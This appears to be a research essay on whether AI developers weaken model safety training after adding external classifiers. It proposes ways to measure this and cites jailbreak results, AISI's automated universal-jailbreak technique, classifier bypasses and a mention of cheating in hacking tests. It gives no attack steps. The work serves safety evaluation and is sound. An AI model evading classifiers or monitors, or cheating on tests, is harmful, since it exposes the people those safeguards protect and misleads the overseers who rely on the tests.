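A successful jailbreak does not prove offsetting, because safeguards also fail at companies that have never relaxed their precautions. AISI has found jailbreaks in systems from every developer it has tested.

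A single regression is also weak evidence, partly because developers run many tests. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and its developer runs 20 independent tests and flags any drop that chance would produce one time in 20. The developer has a 64% chance of finding at least one "regression". In Anthropic's long test conversations about child safety, for example, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% and Mythos 5 in 89%. The margins of error were 6 and 5 points, so Anthropic reasonably treated the two models as equal.

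A lower refusal rate may mean that the model has stopped refusing harmless requests, or that the developer has changed its mind about what is harmful. Fable 5.1's safeguards let anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked. A test written under the older rules would count some of these permitted answers as failures.

The developer may have added the guardrail to allow a wider release, like Fable 5's. It may also be widening access because a rival already offers something similar to everyone.

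### Guardrail-off tests across model generations

The most direct approach is to run the same test, with guardrails off, on every model a developer has released, starting before its first classifier, and compare the scores after the classifier arrived with the earlier trend. Slower improvement could be evidence of offsetting, as well as a fall. If the share of dangerous requests that the underlying model declined had been rising by two percentage points a generation and then levelled off, the developer might have done less further training because it had the classifier. But a model that already declines 99% can gain only one more point, so levelling off near the top is weak evidence.

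Harmful offsetting and efficient substitution both predict an underlying model that is weaker than the trend implied. To tell them apart, testers also have to run the same attacks on the full system. Efficient substitution predicts that the full system will give fewer harmful answers than before, even counting those given to people who reach the model without its classifier, while harmful offsetting predicts that it will give more.

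Results for the same attack with external guardrails on and off are rare. The testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 200 questions about hacking, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful answers to two. Anthropic's system card doesn't include the same attack with the classifiers off, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the model.

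The main confounder is that the tests change. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of covert influence campaigns with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful. It also changed its automated hacking test, removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading the model that checks for cheating. These are probably improvements, but anyone who compares figures across successive system cards could take a worse score caused by a harder test as a sign of a weaker model.

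Anthropic deals with this by rescoring some older models on the current test. The Fable 5.1 card's main comparison of harmful requests includes four of them, all from the Claude 5 generation. None predates Anthropic's use of classifiers, so the comparison lacks a baseline. An outside body could provide one by keeping a fixed set of private questions and running it on both old and new weights.

Testers could also measure what safety training adds by comparing models that have it with models that don't. Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards, and sometimes gives outside testers versions with and without harmlessness training. Comparing these versions in every generation would show whether the difference between them was shrinking. That would help separate changes in safety training from changes in everything else that goes into a model.

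### A comparison of harm areas

Developers add classifiers for some kinds of harm and not others, so the areas without a new classifier can help to estimate what would have happened in the areas with one. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change where a classifier was added) − (change elsewhere)

In this invented example, the figures are the shares of dangerous requests that a model refuses in guardrail-off tests.

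| Harm areas | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added | 97% | 92% | −5 points |
| No classifier | 97% | 96% | −1 point |
| Difference | | | −4 points |

The refusal rate fell by one percentage point in the areas without a classifier, perhaps because the developer was trying to reduce over-refusal everywhere. If it had also fallen by one point in the areas with a classifier, it would have ended at 96% there. It ended at 92%, so we estimate that the classifier lowered the rate by four points. The model now answers 8% of dangerous requests in those areas instead of 4%. With no offsetting, we would expect a difference of about zero.

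This estimate assumes what Roth and colleagues call parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the classifier. That is doubtful here because developers don't choose at random where to use classifiers. They use them for hacking and biology because the danger there is growing, and vetted specialists also want fewer refusals in these areas. The main confounder is that a developer might have relaxed its training for those customers even without the classifier.

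Researchers usually check the assumption by seeing whether the two groups moved together in earlier periods. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences, and mention an alternative that suits this case well, which is to use past changes in the gap between the groups to estimate how much unrelated causes could have moved it this time. Suppose that before the classifier, the gap had never moved by more than two points from one generation to the next. If unrelated causes moved it by no more than that this time, the classifier's effect was between two and six points. If the gap had once moved by five points, the result would be consistent with no effect.

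The choice of scale can matter even more. In the example both groups start at 97%, which hides the problem. Suppose instead that the failure rate rose from 12% to 16% in the areas without a classifier, and still rose from 3% to 8% in the protected areas. In percentage points, the unprotected areas got worse by 4, so we would expect the protected areas to reach 7%, and the classifier's effect is one point. In proportional terms, failures in the unprotected areas rose by a third, so we would expect the protected areas to reach 4%, and the effect is four points. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the parallel trends assumption holds on every scale only under restrictive conditions, such as when treatment is as good as randomly assigned. Researchers should therefore choose a scale and defend it before they see the results.

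Anticipation and spillovers can also bias the estimate. If staff stop improving refusals about hacking while the classifier is still in development, the older model's score will be too low and the estimated effect too small. If they use the time they save to improve refusals about drugs, the comparison group improves and the effect looks too large. Weaker training on hacking could also weaken refusals on every subject, because a model doesn't learn to refuse each kind of request separately. Both groups would then decline, and the estimate would leave out most of the offsetting.

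If a developer adds a classifier for biology and then one for hacking a year later, researchers should compare hacking scores with scores in areas that still have no classifier. Biology would be a poor comparison because its scores may still be changing in response to the earlier classifier.

The test would need many questions, because with 100 for each of the four percentages in the table, the margin of error on the four-point difference is about eight points. With 1,000 each, it is about 2.6 points. But more questions don't make up for the small number of areas. If a developer covers three of 16 areas, one unusual decision about biology could produce the whole result, so the same pattern at several developers would be much more convincing.

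### When the extra failures are harmful

Even if the four-point estimate is right, and the classifier caused the model's failure rate to be 8% instead of 4%, the developer might still have made its system much safer. If the classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests, and its failures are unrelated to the model's, the full system fails on 0.4%. It would have failed on 4% without the classifier, and on 0.2% with the classifier and unchanged training, so the offset ratio is about 5%.

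To call the change harmful, we would need to know more about the system:

- **How well the classifier works against capable attackers.** The full system is worse than it would have been without the classifier only if the classifier misses more than half of the dangerous requests that the model answers.
- **Whether the two safeguards fail together.** If the model answers every request that the classifier misses, the full system fails on 5%, slightly more than the 4% without a classifier.
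- **Who can reach the model without the classifier.** If thieves, insiders and other people who bypass it account for 60% of the expected harm, total harm rises by about a quarter.
- **What the extra answers contain.** Advice on injecting a drug more safely and instructions for making a nerve agent may both count as one failure in a test.

Even if total harm fell, the developer may have relaxed its training more than was best for society, as in the earlier model. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what the training costs.

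### Release rules before and after a guardrail

A guardrail can also change what a developer is willing to release. To study this, researchers need dated records of who could use each model, which requests the rules allowed, and how sensitive the classifiers were. They could compare the rules shortly before and after a guardrail took effect, and check whether rivals without a new guardrail loosened their rules in the same months.

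Fable 5.1 shows what such a record might contain. Anthropic now allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level but still blocks them in compiled programs, the form in which users normally receive software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It also improved the classifiers so that they interfere less with defensive work, but kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Loosening one rule while remaining strict about others is at least consistent with a considered change.

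Under efficient substitution, the developer loosens its rules only for requests that the guardrail can distinguish from dangerous ones, and total expected harm is lower than it would be without the guardrail. Under harmful offsetting, the developer also relaxes rules that the guardrail doesn't support, or releases so much more capability that expected harm rises. For example, a classifier for hacking questions does not justify letting an agent do more without asking.

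The main confounder is the developer's own planning, because a company may build a classifier for a release it has already decided on. Researchers would have to start from the date the company first planned the release and find out what it intended to do if the classifier failed its tests.

### When a guardrail is weaker than the developer believed

How a developer responds to learning that a guardrail is weaker than it thought can show how much it was relying on that guardrail. In the earlier model with two safeguards, a developer that believed its classifier missed 1% of dangerous requests let the underlying model fail on 10%. If it learned that the classifier actually missed 4%, its best response would be to train the underlying model until it failed on only 5%. A developer that had never taken the classifier into account would have no such reason to change its training.

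Researchers would need to know when the developer learned of the classifier's weakness and what it changed in the classifier, training and release rules over the following months. They could compare these changes with those at developers the discovery didn't affect. Under efficient substitution, the developer restores the lost protection by repairing the classifier and testing the repair, or by strengthening other safeguards. Under harmful offsetting, it keeps training and release rules that made sense only with the stronger classifier. If the developer changes nothing, that is hard to interpret without separate evidence that it had relaxed something earlier.

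In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This was worse news for developers with strong defences than for those whose models already fell to simple attacks. If the well-defended developers had been relying on their classifiers, their next models should have improved more than the others' in tests with the guardrails off. The developers may have learned of the technique before February, so researchers would need the date of any private warning.

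Publicity is the main confounder. After a well-known failure, a company faces pressure from customers and officials to tighten everything, whether or not it had relaxed anything before. For example, Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5's classifiers under government pressure is weak evidence of what it would have done without that pressure. Weaknesses that testers report privately would make a cleaner test.

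### Budgets and launch decisions

Internal records may come closest to showing what a developer would have done otherwise, because companies make plans before they know how well a classifier will work. Suppose a developer budgets 10,000 hours of staff time for refusal training. A month later, the classifier does better than expected in tests, and a manager cuts the budget to 6,000 hours, citing the test results. The original plan is then good evidence of what would have happened without those results.

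An investigator could collect planned and actual spending on safety training, the computing time it used, and the documents executives had when they approved a launch. They could then compare plans from before and after each important classifier test, both in the areas the test covered and in other areas. Under efficient substitution, the records should show that someone estimated the risk of the whole system, including what would happen if the classifier failed, before cutting the training. Under harmful offsetting, they should show cuts that relied on a single reassuring score or went ahead after staff had pointed out serious gaps.

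Records can mislead, because people write them partly to justify decisions and protect themselves. A manager who wants to cut a budget for other reasons may cite the classifier because it sounds responsible. A developer that expects an investigation may write less down. And if an organisation drifts into accepting more risk, as Diane Vaughan thought happened before the Challenger disaster, there will be no memo recording a decision to do so. Investigators should give more weight to changes in hours and spending than to the reasons in the minutes, because budgets are harder to distort than explanations.

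### An experiment based on an AI race

An experiment that assigns guardrails at random can show how developers would have behaved without them. No one seems to have published such an experiment with AI developers, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a useful template.

In the experiment, people recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned more money straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units a player could earn in a round.

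Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything. The chance of a setback was

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had a setback lost all their earnings from the race.

The best choice depended heavily on what the rival did. In a nine-round race, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 60%, a player whose rival always chose Safe would earn 59 units on average by always choosing Safe and about 49 by always choosing Unsafe. If the rival always chose Unsafe, the player would earn about 5 units by always choosing Safe and about 27 by always choosing Unsafe.

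In the final sample of 338 people, players chose Unsafe in 55.8% of rounds when the maximum risk was 60% and in 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that the greater risk would make people more careful, and it didn't. They then added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe in 64.0% of rounds. (A caption in the paper reverses this result, but the summary statistics are clear.)

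Lowering the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 10% is a little like adding a guardrail, because it makes the same reckless choice less dangerous. People did choose Unsafe more often, as risk compensation predicts, but this had little effect on their total risk. At the 60% maximum, the average share of Unsafe choices gave a winner a 33.5% chance of a setback. The lower maximum would have cut this to 5.6% if behaviour had not changed, but the observed increase in Unsafe choices brought it to 6.4%, which gives an offset ratio of about 3%.

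Even that small effect is uncertain. The researchers recruited the 10% group later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The players also risked only their own money, so the experiment did not test the most worrying feature of risk-taking by AI developers, which is that it can harm other people.

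The rival's previous choice predicted behaviour better. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, allowing for the player's own last choice and position in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis and don't claim that it is causal. But if real developers behave similarly, a guardrail that lets one company release faster could lead its rivals to take more risk even if they have no guardrail of their own, and a study of the first company alone would miss this effect.

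Researchers could test offsetting with a game in which paired players divide a budget between speed and safety training. A random half of the pairs would get a classifier that catches most failures. Failures should harm someone outside the game, for instance by reducing a real donation to charity. In some pairs, only one player should have the classifier, so that researchers can see how the other responds.

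Players with a classifier would spend less on training under efficient substitution, but the charity would still lose less than it does without the classifier, whereas it would lose more under harmful offsetting. Another group could see a flattering but accurate test result, such as a week of failed attacks, to find out whether players read too much into it.

Random assignment removes the usual concern that those who get a guardrail already differ from those who don't. The main remaining doubt is whether people playing for a bonus of at most £5 behave like a company with billions at stake. The words SAFE and UNSAFE on the screen may also have encouraged some players to behave well.

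Researchers could get closer to real decisions by questioning the people who make them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a suitable method on language models. In one version of a question, respondents read about a risky option and say how likely they are to choose it. The other version adds that the organisation has introduced a rule that reduces the risk. Any difference between the answers measures risk compensation. Safety staff and executives could each answer one version of a question about releasing a model. Their answers would show what they think they would do, which may be more cautious than what they do in the month before a launch.

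### What is public and what developers would have to disclose

Anthropic's system cards contain some of the necessary data. The card for Fable 5.1 has results without the production classifiers, an overall score for single harmful requests, separate scores for subjects such as child safety and self-harm, and charts of longer conversations by subject. But it doesn't list the single-request scores for all 16 policy areas, so nobody outside the company can do the full comparison of harm areas. It also doesn't report how much effort went into safety training.

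The best comparison between developers is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. By then the institute had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems. In two tests on biological misuse, an expert broke one system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed over seven hours and a new method to break a system released six months later. Protection was often much weaker outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute attributes the differences between systems mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they chose to protect.

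In data from a public competition, more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer that does less safety training therefore can't count on its next model being safer because it is more capable.

These results don't show whether strong classifiers are paired with weaker models. The institute measured how long each system's combined safeguards took to defeat, and a system whose safeguards are strong in biology and weak elsewhere could have any kind of underlying model. The institute also didn't name the models, so outsiders can't match the results to the dates when particular developers added classifiers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists transparency among the reasons for publishing the results. But the institute has described its work with Anthropic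 and OpenAI as voluntary, and companies might cooperate less if it named the weakest systems. None of the red-team posts that AISI had listed by November 23, 2026 appears to update the comparison.

| Evidence | What is public | What developers would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail-off tests over time | Scores for recent Claude models, on tests that change | Scores on one fixed test for every model since before the first classifier |
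| Comparison of harm areas | Scores for some areas | Scores for every area, with the date and scope of each classifier |
| Harm from the full system | Bounty results and selected attacks | How often the model and classifier fail on the same request, and how much use bypasses the classifier |
| Release rules | Launch announcements and current policies | A dated list of changes to access, rules and thresholds, with reasons |
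| Response to weaknesses | A few well-known cases, such as Fable 5's bypass | When the company learned of each serious weakness and what it changed |
| Budgets and decisions | Occasional figures on staff transfers | Planned and actual spending on safety training, and launch papers |

Much of this shouldn't be fully public. A list of requests that defeat both safeguards would help attackers, and developers could train their models on test questions they had seen. An outside body could hold the questions, inspect the budgets in confidence and publish only the results, along with the kinds of attack it used. It would have to disclose the kinds of attack because the choice can affect the results. In November 2026 AISI described a case in which that choice could make a monitor look more reliable than it was.

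If guardrail-off scores were published regularly, developers would have more reason to keep up their safety training, because outsiders would compare the scores. That is mostly good, but developers might concentrate on the plainly worded requests that tests tend to use and neglect the disguised ones that get past classifiers. The fixed test would therefore also need a private set of disguised requests. The outside body would have to replace some of these as attackers found new methods, and run the old and new questions side by side for at least one generation of models.
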